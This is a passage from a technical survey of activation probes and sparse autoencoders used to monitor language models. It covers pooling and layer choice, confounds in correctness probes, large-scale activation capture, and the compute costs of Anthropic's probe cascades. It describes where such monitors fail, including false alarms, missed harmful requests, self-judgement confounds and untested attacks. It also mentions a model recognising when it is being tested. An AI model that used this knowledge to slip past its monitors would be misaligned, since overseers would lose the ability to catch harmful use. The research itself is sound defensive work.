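Here *x_s* is the activation at token *s*, and *q* and *v* are the two lists. In the example, *q·x* is 5 for the four harmful tokens and 0 for ordinary ones. Those four tokens make up 4% of the text but receive 86% of the total weight. However, if *q·x* is also 5 for "emergency", that word receives 60% of the weight in a harmless text of the same length and causes a false alarm. The real attention probe made this mistake. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the team deleted "emergency". It also made the opposite mistake on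 a message that mentioned a jammer, giving most weight to the innocuous words "research" and "purposes" and classifying the message as low-stakes.

On the high-stakes test sets, attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, with similar results. (Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which tokens with higher scores count for more.) Using only the last token consistently gave poor results. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires context from the whole conversation, which is lost when a probe uses only the maximum or the last token.

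In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite for requests about biological weapons. They report that a mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, because the dangerous content may be a tiny part of a long input. They kept the mean for training, but in use they replaced it with an exponential moving average, in which each new value is the average of the current token's score and the previous value. They took the highest value it reached as the conversation's score. This probe did much better than the mean probe. With the example's scores converted to probabilities, the hidden request reaches 0.88 and the lone "emergency" only 0.63.

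A second remedy in the same work is to append a question asking whether the text contains harmful biological information and attach the probe to the question's final token, where predicting the answer depends on the relevant evidence. This method performed about as well as the moving average but requires the model to process extra text.

The pooling method therefore has to suit what the probe is meant to detect. High stakes are often a property of a whole conversation, which favours some kind of average. A dangerous request, however, may be one sentence, and a security flaw may be a line or two of code. That would explain why Wiryadi's search selected the maximum or a sliding window for all five models.

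The same difficulty affects training. If a conversation becomes harmful only in its last sentence, labelling every token as harmful trains the probe to flag the harmless opening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a training method that emphasizes the tokens most relevant to the harm, so the probe can confidently score the opening as harmless.

### How much the layer matters

Researchers have reached different conclusions about which layers work. Cunningham and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that probe quality stayed high right up to the final layer in early experiments on Anthropic's models. They give this as a reason for retraining only the last layers of a model as a classifier. Google DeepMind's Gemini probes use a single middle layer. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes worked best a little before the middle of the model and slowly got worse in later layers,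 while Wiryadi's choices ranged from layer 7 of 62 in DeepSeek-Coder to about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B.

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so later layers tend to retain a concept once an earlier layer has written it there. A probe may therefore work almost equally well at many layers. When performance is nearly flat across layers, the best-scoring layer is weak evidence of where the model does the relevant computation.

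In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, independent researcher Henry (2026) argues that the usual search for one best layer hides how a concept develops. He tracked seven concepts, such as sentiment and causation, through 35 models. At each layer he measured separation, which is the distance between the average activations of two contrasting sets of texts divided by the typical spread within each set. Separation often peaked at more than one layer. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, separation for the order of events in time peaked at layers 4 and 12. A search for the best layer would find only layer 12, but removing the concept's direction at either layer substantially reduced the separation there.

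Henry divides each curve at its low points and calls the resulting ranges concept allocation zones. He counts an average of 2.2 per concept in each model, but that number depends on how small a bump the method accepts as a peak. The method also assigns every layer to some zone, and in GPT-2 XL the zone for causation covers all 48 layers. The zones alone are therefore weak evidence that concepts form over a range of layers. The multiple peaks are stronger evidence, but they come from a single-author preprint whose second version retracts some claims from the first. Henry also acknowledges that the separation measure is only a rough guide to how well a trained probe would do.

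Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), adds that a concept's direction may still be rotating at the layer where separation peaks. In *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, a blog post announcing both papers, Henry concludes that probing at a fixed layer is unreliable, but that doesn't follow from rotation alone. A probe trained and used at layer 31 always reads the direction at the same stage of its rotation. Rotation causes trouble when someone applies a direction from layer 31 at layer 40. A sweep avoids this by training a new probe at each layer.

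The post also warns that the wrong layer yields only noise, but the revised paper is more cautious. The choice of layer matters less in models where a concept's direction persists through all the later layers. In other models, the signal is concentrated near the peak, and a researcher who works elsewhere may miss it. Since nobody knows in advance which kind a new model is, a coarse sweep is still worth doing. Testing every fifth layer is enough to show whether the signal stays flat across layers or peaks sharply.

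### What the labels leave out

A sweep can find the layer where a probe best predicts the labels, but it cannot show whether the probe has learned the intended concept or something that usually accompanies it. For example, a probe meant to detect whether a model's answer is correct might instead detect whether the model would call its answer correct. If the two always match, probes for either one give identical results, and even if they match on only 95 answers out of 100, a probe that tracks only the model's self-judgement is still 95% accurate on correctness.

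*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* separates correctness from the model's own judgement of its answer by collecting cases where they conflict. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times and then judged whether an answer was right. In some conflicts, a model gives a wrong answer, such as 197 for 14 × 14, and then labels it correct; in others, it gives the right answer and then labels it wrong. A direction that tracks correctness should score the rejected right answer higher than the accepted wrong one.

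The usual correctness direction is the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. When this direction was computed from mathematics questions and tested on questions about film actors, or vice versa, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This happened in all eight combinations of model and test, with an AUROC for the backwards ranking between 0.57 and 0.87. The direction mostly tracked whether the model endorsed its answer, even though it was computed only from correctness labels and transferred to a new subject, which would normally suggest that a probe has found something general.

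Choosing another layer would rarely have helped. The experiments also estimated separate directions for self-judgement and correctness, and the self-judgement direction transferred better in 255 of 280 combinations of model, test and layer. The conflict cases were deliberately selected so that the model was confident, so the results do not show how often such a probe would fail in ordinary use. They also do not show whether a more complex probe could isolate correctness. But the conflict cases are the ones that matter for a monitor meant to catch a model that is confidently wrong, and ordinary test data may contain too few of them to expose the problem.

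A researcher can build such a test only for a confounder they suspect and can label. They must also anticipate the target concept and label examples of it. McKenzie and colleagues say that deciding in advance which concepts to monitor is a significant practical challenge, because a team that overlooks a risk will have no probe for it. They suggest probes for scheming by the model as future work, and those would need examples labelled as scheming. Without labels, a researcher can still save the activations from all 80 layers but can't score the layers to choose between them.

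## Recording activations at scale: one layer of Kimi K2, every layer of Gemma 3

A sparse autoencoder needs a very large number of activations to train on, but no labels. The high-stakes probe on Llama 3.3 70B was trained on about 8,000 messages, while autoencoders for large models are trained on billions of tokens. Before training starts, someone has to run the model over all that text, copy the activations off the GPUs and save them.

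Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability services, recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, describes recording the residual stream after one layer for 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. The compressed recording takes up about 33 terabytes (TB).

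### Checking the figures

Kimi K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, all but one of the 61 layers work this way. Each has 384 experts and selects eight per token, plus one that every token uses. The experts hold most of the parameters, but they all add their output to the same residual stream, which is 7,168 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, one layer therefore needs

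*3 billion tokens × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 43 TB*

Goodfire does not state the precision, but two bytes per value is usual, which would mean compression saved about 23%. If every layer compressed equally well, all 61 would take about 2,000 TB, or 2 petabytes (PB).

The reported speed was 14,000 tokens per second on each node, a server with eight GPUs. At that speed, ten nodes process 3 billion tokens in just under six hours. That is about 480 GPU-hours, compared with the thousands it took to train cross-layer transcoders on a 9-billion-parameter model. Goodfire says that a naive method running at 100 tokens per second would take over a year, although it works out at 347 days. Its more useful comparison is with a simpler method that would take close to a week on the same ten nodes, which makes the optimised one nearly 30 times faster.

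The difficulty in recording more layers would be moving the data. One layer produces about 200 megabytes per second on each node, so all 61 would produce about 12 gigabytes per second. Recording them all would not require more forward passes, because each pass already computes every layer.

The number of parameters has little effect on these totals. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters and the same 61 layers of width 7,168 as Kimi K2, so its activations would take the same space. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, again of width 7,168. Recording one layer would take the same storage as for Kimi K2, and recording every layer would take about 50% more. Llama 3.3 70B, with 80 layers of width 8,192, produces more residual-stream data per token than Kimi K2. Developers have made recent models larger mainly by adding experts,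 which doesn't widen the residual stream. Saving the internal activations of Kimi K2's experts as well would add 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 numbers per token in each layer, more than twice the width of the residual stream.

### Why fast inference software resists recording

Researchers usually record activations with a hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes computing. Hooks are easy to use in research software that handles one batch of text at a time. To reach tens of thousands of tokens per second, Goodfire needed an inference server, software that companies use to serve models to many users at once. Goodfire chose SGLang, one of the two leading open-source servers along with vLLM. Several of the techniques that speed up these servers also make hooks unreliable.

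Continuous batching merges tokens from different requests into one long array to keep the GPUs busy. If three documents have 5, 3 and 4 tokens, the layer outputs 12 vectors in a row with no markers between documents, so the recorder has to save the boundaries separately.

Chunked prefill splits long documents across several forward passes, so the recorder needs each chunk's starting position to match vectors to tokens. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, for example, the 100th vector in a document's third chunk belongs to token 8,292.

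Tensor parallelism divides each layer's weights among several GPUs, eight in this case. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the layer's output is the sum. Suppose two GPUs compute [1, 2] and [3, −1]. Neither has the true output, [4, 1], until they exchange results, and then both do. A hook that runs before the exchange saves only a partial result, while one that runs on every GPU afterwards saves duplicates. Goodfire captures the residual stream just after the GPUs have combined their results and added the MLP block's contribution.

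CUDA graphs are prerecorded sequences of GPU instructions that the server replays to save time. Because the instructions are fixed, it is hard to include a hook that decides on each replay whether to save activations.

Goodfire avoided this last problem by recording only during prefill, the phase in which a model processes existing text. Prefill is fast because the model processes many tokens in parallel. CUDA graphs matter mostly during decoding, when the model generates one token at a time. For training data, Goodfire could have the model generate its responses first and then feed them back in as input. Later tokens cannot change earlier activations, so the second pass produces essentially the same activations as the original generation. This method doesn't work for a monitor that has to stop a harmful answer partway through, because the monitor needs the activations during decoding.

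### The capture pipeline

Copying activations from a GPU to the computer's main memory is slow compared with the model's own calculations. If the model had to wait for each copy, the server would lose most of its speed. Goodfire divided the job into three steps that run in parallel:

1. During the forward pass, the server copies the activation to a reserved area of the same GPU's memory, which is quick because the data stays on the GPU. It also adds a short record to a queue, giving the location of the copy, the text it came from and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
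2. A separate thread on the CPU waits for that signal and then moves the activation to pinned memory, a part of main memory that the GPU can transfer data to directly.
3. A writer thread splits each batch back into documents, works out every token's position, compresses the data and saves it to disk.

Mistakes in the third step would be easy to miss. An autoencoder trains on the activations alone, so it would learn just as well if the software had matched them to the wrong documents. The mistake would matter later, when someone looked up the texts that activate a feature and found the wrong ones.

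Goodfire does not report how fast the server runs without recording, so the slowdown from recording is unknown. vLLM-Lens, a free add-on for vLLM released through the UK government's GitHub account, was about 20% slower than vLLM alone in its developers' test when it saved one layer's activations at every token. The test generated 1,000 completions with the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B on one GPU. vLLM-Lens was 8 times faster than the widely used Hugging Face Transformers library and nearly 45 times faster than TransformerLens, a library built for interpretability. Much of that advantage presumably comes from vLLM itself. The developers acknowledge that they had tuned vLLM-Lens on the cluster they used for the test, and that a forthcoming version of nnsight, a rival tool, matched it on one GPU in a provisional trial.

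Researchers trade flexibility for this speed. vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream, which is enough for most probes but not for circuit tracing, because that requires testing individual attention heads and edges. Users have to write their own hooks for other locations.

vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations in under four and a half minutes on Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, and in about two minutes on Gemma 3 27B. Kimi needed 16 GPUs and Gemma two, so the larger model used about 18 times as much GPU time. One reason to study the larger model anyway is that Read and colleagues (2026), whom the tool's developers cite, found signs that Kimi K2.5 recognised when it was being tested but found no such signs in smaller models.

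### Training the dictionary

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define a sparse autoencoder with two equations. The encoder converts an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, and the decoder uses them to build an approximation *x̂*:

*f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)*

*x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec*

The function σ sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero. Each column of *W_dec* is one feature's direction, so the approximation is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Training adjusts all of these values to minimise

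*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × number of active features*

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second charges a fixed price, λ, for every feature in use.

Suppose the activation is [3.2, 3.9] and the dictionary contains the directions [1, 0], [0, 1] and [0.6, 0.8]. The first two directions together reproduce the activation exactly. The third alone, at a strength of 5.04, gives about [3.02, 4.03], with a squared error of 0.05. If λ is 0.5, the loss is 1.0 for the exact reconstruction and 0.55 for the approximate one, so training favours the one-feature approximation.

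This preference for fewer features can also produce unwanted entries that combine concepts. If [1, 0] stands for "red" and [0, 1] for "square", then [0.6, 0.8] stands for something like "red square". If that combination comes up often, training favors giving it a separate entry. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) presents evidence that larger dictionaries may add such narrow combinations as well as concepts that smaller dictionaries lack. A dictionary ten times larger therefore won't necessarily contain ten times as many distinct concepts.

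According to Goodfire, tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful autoencoder on a smaller model, but a model the size of Kimi K2 requires billions because it encodes more concepts and finer distinctions. The argument is plausible for rare concepts. If a concept occurs once per million tokens, 30 million tokens contain about 30 examples and 3 billion contain about 3,000. A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts but needs enough text containing them to learn them.

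Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion tokens on models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, more than the 3 billion tokens Goodfire used on a model with a trillion parameters. They set the amount by dictionary size, using 4 billion tokens for about 16,000 features and 16 billion for about a million. The amount of data therefore depends heavily on how detailed a dictionary the team wants. A larger model probably justifies a more detailed dictionary, but neither team measured how fast the data requirement grows with model size. Goodfire describes its 3 billion tokens as enough for an initial pass.

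A dictionary for a single location can have nearly as many weights as the model. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream is 3,584 numbers wide, so a dictionary with a million features has about 7.5 billion weights. A smaller dictionary, with 131,000 features, took 45 milliseconds to process each batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about a day.

### Every layer of a smaller model

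Goodfire recorded one location in a very large model, while Google DeepMind has recorded every layer of much smaller ones. The original Gemma Scope covered all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B version. In each fully covered layer, the team trained separate autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The main release contained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. The project used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

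Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) gives larger figures. The team stored about 110 PB of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to cover the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

| Project | Largest model | Locations recorded | Data stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | 27 billion parameters | Three per layer in the 2B and 9B models, three layers of the 27B model | about 22 PB |
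| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | 27 billion parameters | Three per layer in all five models | about 110 PB |
| Goodfire (2026) | 1 trillion parameters | One layer | 0.033 PB |

The amount of data stored depends more on the research plan than on the model. Lieberum and colleagues used more tokens than Goodfire and saved each number in four bytes instead of two, so they needed about 100 TB for each location in Gemma 2 9B, roughly three times what Goodfire needed for a layer twice as wide.

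The team stored the activations instead of rerunning the model for every training run because they calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating it once. Storing the data also let them retrain autoencoders with different settings whenever they liked. Disk speed then became the bottleneck. Training one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gigabyte per second, so the team built shared servers that read each batch once and sent it to several training jobs.

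A company with Google's resources could probably afford to build a similar suite of dictionaries for Kimi K2. Activations from three locations in each of its 61 layers, recorded over 8 billion tokens at four bytes per number, would take up about 42 PB if all three locations are as wide as the residual stream. One dictionary of 262,000 features at each location would make 183 dictionaries with about 690 billion weights in total. Both totals are lower than Google DeepMind's for Gemma Scope 2. However, this estimate leaves out the computing needed to train the suite and the variants that researchers usually want for comparison. The suite would also contain 48 million features for people or other models to interpret.

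Autoencoders for individual layers do not show how features in different layers interact. In the accompanying technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe tools that span several layers, including cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP block computes, whereas an autoencoder reproduces an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can contribute to the output of every later MLP block, so each feature needs a separate set of weights for each of those blocks. With a fixed number of features per layer, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of weights. McDougall and colleagues used specialised software to keep the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but still had to spread the weights over many chips.

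Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For Gemma 3 27B, its multi-layer tool covers four of the 62 layers. The company's announcement overstates this coverage when it suggests that researchers could use the suite to trace risks across the model's entire "brain".

The team also saved work by building the multi-layer tools from trained single-layer ones and by adapting the base models' autoencoders to the chat versions. Developers who update a model may therefore be able to adapt its old dictionaries with much less training than the originals needed.

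### Whether the dictionaries repay their cost

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. They published the results in March 2025, nine months before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2. Linear probes did better and need far less compute. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

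*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the source of the 113-task comparison that Peng and colleagues cite, tested autoencoders in several conditions where they might be expected to help. On average, ordinary classifiers did better in every condition, and adding autoencoder-based probes to the available methods brought no consistent gain. Autoencoders looked promising at first on tasks closer to discovery, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions, but that this is different from believing that current autoencoders work well.

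Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 anyway. McDougall and colleagues say they are "less excited" about designing new kinds of autoencoder and more interested in using existing ones to debug strange behaviour and trace circuits, so the release is less contradictory than it looks. They list comparisons with simple baselines among the open problems for other researchers and note that the field has no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality.

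In their ICML 2026 defence of autoencoders, Peng and colleagues reply that such negative results come from tasks with known concepts, while recent successes involve finding unknown ones. This answers the harmful-intent result, but is a weaker answer to the experiments on misleading correlations, where the aim was to discover something and simpler methods did about as well.

A dictionary also has to contain an unknown concept before anyone can find it there. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features in artificial data built from a known set. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, and nobody has a complete list of their true features to check against. If dictionaries for real models miss a similar share, researchers can still use them to find leads, such as a worrying feature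 for which they can then collect labelled examples and train a linear probe. But the dictionaries would be nearly useless for ruling anything out, so researchers would learn very little from finding no feature for deception.

Goodfire has not yet published evidence that would settle the question for very large models. Before its work on Kimi K2 Thinking, it trained two sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, as described in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it shows example features and reports that turning them up or down changes the model's reasoning partway through. This is evidence that some features affect the model, but Goodfire gives no reconstruction error and no comparison with a linear probe or a simpler steering method. It also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells Goodfire Ember, a hosted service built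 on sparse autoencoders. Recording activations is less risky than training an autoencoder on them, because a researcher with a specific target and some labels can use the same capture software to train an ordinary probe.

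## What probes cost to run: Anthropic's misuse classifiers

A deployed probe has to score every token that users send and the model writes. The usual alternative is a second language model that checks the same conversation. Anthropic had built such classifiers to stop people from using its Claude models to develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but they were expensive. In their 2025 study of cheaper methods, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of inference (running a trained model).

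Much of that expense comes from duplicated work, because Haiku has to run its own forward pass over text that Sonnet has already processed. A probe instead uses activations that Sonnet computes anyway to produce its answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about a later version of the system, describes these activations as normally "used, then discarded".

### Counting the operations

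A dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, performs about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. This excludes the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. A linear probe on a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, as in Llama 3.3 70B, needs 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token.

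| What runs on each token | Operations | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1.4 × 10^11 | 100% |
| One linear probe | 16,384 | 0.00001% |
| One probe on each of 80 layers | 1.3 million | 0.001% |
| 10,000 probes on each of 80 layers | 1.3 × 10^10 | 9% |

The last row describes 800,000 probes. At two bytes per weight, they would take 13 gigabytes of memory, again about 9% of what the model needs. Nobody has labelled data for nearly that many concepts. In a blog summary of their work on high-stakes conversations, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues imagine running more than 50 probes at once. Fifty probes on one layer would add 0.0006%.

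Probes take a smaller share of a model's compute as the model gets wider. A standard transformer with *L* layers of width *d* has roughly 12*Ld*² parameters, so a forward pass takes about 24*Ld*² operations per token. A probe on every layer adds 2*Ld*. That is 1/(12*d*) of the forward pass, regardless of the number of layers, or 0.001% at a width of 8,192 and half that at twice the width. The share is higher in a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2, but it is still tiny.

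A probe also needs far less computation than a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B takes about 8 billion. The calculation assumes that the 27B model has 46 layers, but it has 62. With the correct number, the 4B model still needs more than 10,000 times as many operations as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues put the ratio at about a million for their own probe, which is roughly right. Their attention probe has two lists of 8,192 weights, so it needs about 33,000 operations per token, and a language model with 12 billion parameters needs about 730,000 times as many.

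All these ratios are calculated as if obtaining the activations took no resources. They include only arithmetic, not the time spent moving data or the work of engineers who build and maintain the system.

### Anthropic's comparison

Cunningham and colleagues used Claude 3.5 models to write about 70,000 training prompts, half requesting information about building biological weapons and half harmless. The largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family served as the protected model, and the team trained four smaller models from the same family as separate classifiers. They studied only prompts, which make up the vast majority of the tokens that a deployed model processes. A prompt classifier processes the same text as the model it protects, so the two can share computation.

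The test set included about 6,500 harmful prompts, of which 2,500 were real attempts that had gotten a harmful answer from a Claude model. The team scored each monitor with a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. A company that screens millions of harmless prompts needs a monitor that works at low false-alarm rates.

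The table lists the monitors from best to worst, with the computing that each one adds as a percentage of the protected model's own.

| Monitor | Added computing |
|---|---|
| The full-size model, retrained as a classifier | 100% |
| The full-size model with only its last layer retrained | 4.25% (illustrative) |
| Separate classifier, large | 25% |
| Separate classifier, medium | 9% |
| Probe with an appended question | 3% |
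| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Separate classifier, small | 2% |
| Separate classifier, extra small | 0.6% |
| Probe averaged over the whole prompt | 0.1% (illustrative) |

Cunningham and colleagues summarise their probes as matching a classifier 2% of the model's size, though their detailed results place the two better probes between the 2% and 9% classifiers. The retrained layer slightly outperformed the 25% classifier. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement. A retrained layer probably did so much better than a linear probe on similar activations because it can combine information across tokens and in nonlinear ways.

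The team marks three of the compute figures as illustrative because the true values depend on confidential details of the architecture. The 0.1% allowed for a probe is more than 8,000 times the figure for one probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. The 4.25% for the retrained layer may be the 3% for the appended question, which that layer also uses, plus 1.25% for running one layer out of 80. The 3% is at best an average, because the question is about 90 words long, or perhaps 120 tokens, which adds 3% to a prompt of 4,000 tokens but 30% to a prompt of 400.

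Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, could improve the separate classifiers enough to favour small models again. They did not test attacks aimed at their probes, so the ranking applies only to attempts that people had made against other systems.

### Paying for the expensive classifier only when necessary

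A cascade combines a cheap monitor with an accurate one. The cheap monitor screens everything and passes on anything that scores above a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its cost as

*total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost*

where *f* is the fraction of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. They leave harmful prompts out of the calculation because these make up a negligible share of real traffic.

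Suppose the first stage is a probe that uses 0.1% as much computation as the protected model, and the second is the full-size classifier, which uses 100%. If the probe passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1%. If it passes on only 2.5%, the total falls to 2.6%. Cutting the probe's own computation tenfold would save less than 0.1 percentage points. A retrained layer is a more accurate first stage, but it uses 4.25%, so it would have to pass on only 0.85% of harmless prompts to match the 5.1% total.

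In the experiments, cascades that began with the moving-average probe or the retrained layer used less than a tenth of the full-size classifier's compute, with no significant loss of performance. The probe was the best first stage for compute budgets under 5%. Some cascades even did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone. The team attributes this to the two stages making different mistakes, so that the first stage removed more false alarms than real cases. However, if the first stage scores a harmful prompt too low, the second stage never processes it.

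Anthropic later built this design into a working system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the computing cost of four versions relative to the first.

| System | Relative computing | Sent to a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | – |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150% | – |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | about 10% |
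| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | about 5.5% |

The cascade formula accounts for the last improvement. Suppose the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The small first-stage classifier uses about a third of that and sends on 10% of exchanges, so the total is 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433 units per exchange. The first stage makes up 77% of this, the same share that the paper reports. A probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5%, which brings the total to 0.055. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, close to the paper's figure of roughly 8. Most of the saving came from eliminating the compute used by the small classifier, which had to run on every exchange.

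These percentages are relative to Anthropic's older classifiers, which themselves use far less computing than the model they protect. Anthropic says the first generation increased computing by 23.7%, and the new system would add roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The figures agree fairly well, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less computing than Opus.

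McKenzie and colleagues saved much less compute with their cascade. Their probe scores every conversation and sends the ones it is least certain about to a language model. When that model was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, sending it 40% of conversations gave the same performance as sending it all of them. The cascade therefore used about 2.5 times less compute than running Llama on every conversation, even though the probe alone uses around a million times less than a language model. One likely reason the savings were smaller is that half of the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, whereas nearly all of Anthropic's traffic is harmless and easy to dismiss. Kramár and colleagues also found that a cascade worked well for Gemini.

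### Reading every layer at once

Because probes take so little computing, Anthropic could avoid choosing a layer. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* joins the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list and learns a weight for each number. Its score is the same as the sum of separate linear scores, one per layer:

*w·[x₁, x₂, … x_L] = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_L·x_L*

It therefore costs as much as one probe on each layer, or about 0.001% of a forward pass in the 70-billion-parameter example.

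The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a fixed test set when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse. In the layer sweep on Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy changed little from one layer to the next beyond layer 30. The two results are compatible because the sweep compared single layers, and two layers that are equally informative alone can still contain different information.

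Using every layer makes training harder, because an 80-layer model produces 80 times as much data per token as a single layer. Anthropic's team found that moving activations out of GPU memory took far longer than recomputing them, so they ran the model during probe training and saved no activations. Google DeepMind had found the opposite for Gemma Scope, where storing activations was much more efficient than regenerating them. The results probably differed because Google DeepMind trained large autoencoders on the same activations many times, while Anthropic's probes are small enough to train many variants side by side in a single pass.

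### Delay, memory and upkeep

Operation counts do not measure how long users wait. A small separate classifier can check a prompt in parallel with the main model, so it need not delay the first word of the answer. A probe with an appended question does delay it, because the main model has to process the question. When the monitor checks the answer as the model writes it, probes have the shorter delay. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a probe can produce its score while the model generates a token, but a separate classifier lags by at least one forward pass.

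*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports the smallest measured delay. Capturing activations from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model added 0.067% to the running time when the model processed eight inputs together. The captured activations took up 4 to 41 mebibytes, depending on text length. The delay does not include the probe's calculation or whatever happens after an alarm.

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measured a complete probe on a server handling up to 32 simultaneous requests to the language model Ling-3.0-flash. When the probe also covered the prompt, the wait for the first token rose by 0.86% to 2.25%. The time between later tokens rose by less than 0.5%. Neither increase grew with the number of simultaneous requests. Both increases were far larger than the operation count would predict, so most of the added time presumably comes from the surrounding software.

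Poor software can make the delay much worse. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) tested an existing tool that adds hooks to the vLLM server. At one request per second, the median wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds. The hooks stalled the model during every copy and prevented it from using CUDA graphs. Goodfire's design had avoided both problems. The paper's own library added less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests per second.

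Those tools export whole activations, but a deployed probe does not have to. One layer's activation at a width of 8,192 takes up 16 kilobytes per token. The probe can do its multiplication on the GPU and export only the result, a single number that takes up a few bytes. Engineers still have to add that calculation to the inference server.

Probes also save memory, because a separate classifier needs room for its own weights. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared the two approaches on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The model used 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes of GPU memory with probes attached and 8.0 to 22.8 gigabytes with a separate classifier. The highest figure came from an 8-billion-parameter classifier.

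Upkeep is a disadvantage of probes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor depends on one version of a model, while a text classifier works on prompts and answers from any version. Rechecking probes after an update takes more work the more of them there are, even when running them takes negligible compute.

### Whether a monitor needs the original activations

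A probe takes little compute because it reuses activations from the run that produced the answer. Those activations might also be more informative than anything a monitor could get from the text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this on four Qwen and Gemma models with 12 to 32 billion parameters.

In their main task, a model reads a personal story from an online forum and judges whether the writer was in the wrong. The user also hints at a preferred answer. The researchers kept only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Their monitor, which is more powerful than a linear probe, is a set of added weights that switch on after the conversation ends. These weights let the model use its internal state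 from the conversation to answer a yes-or-no question about that conversation.

They trained one monitor on the original conversations and three others on altered versions, which they ran through the same model. One alteration paraphrased the user's message, another kept the exact words but packed the whole conversation into a single message, and the third added an instruction saying that the conversation was a replay. All four monitors had to predict the model's behaviour in the original run.

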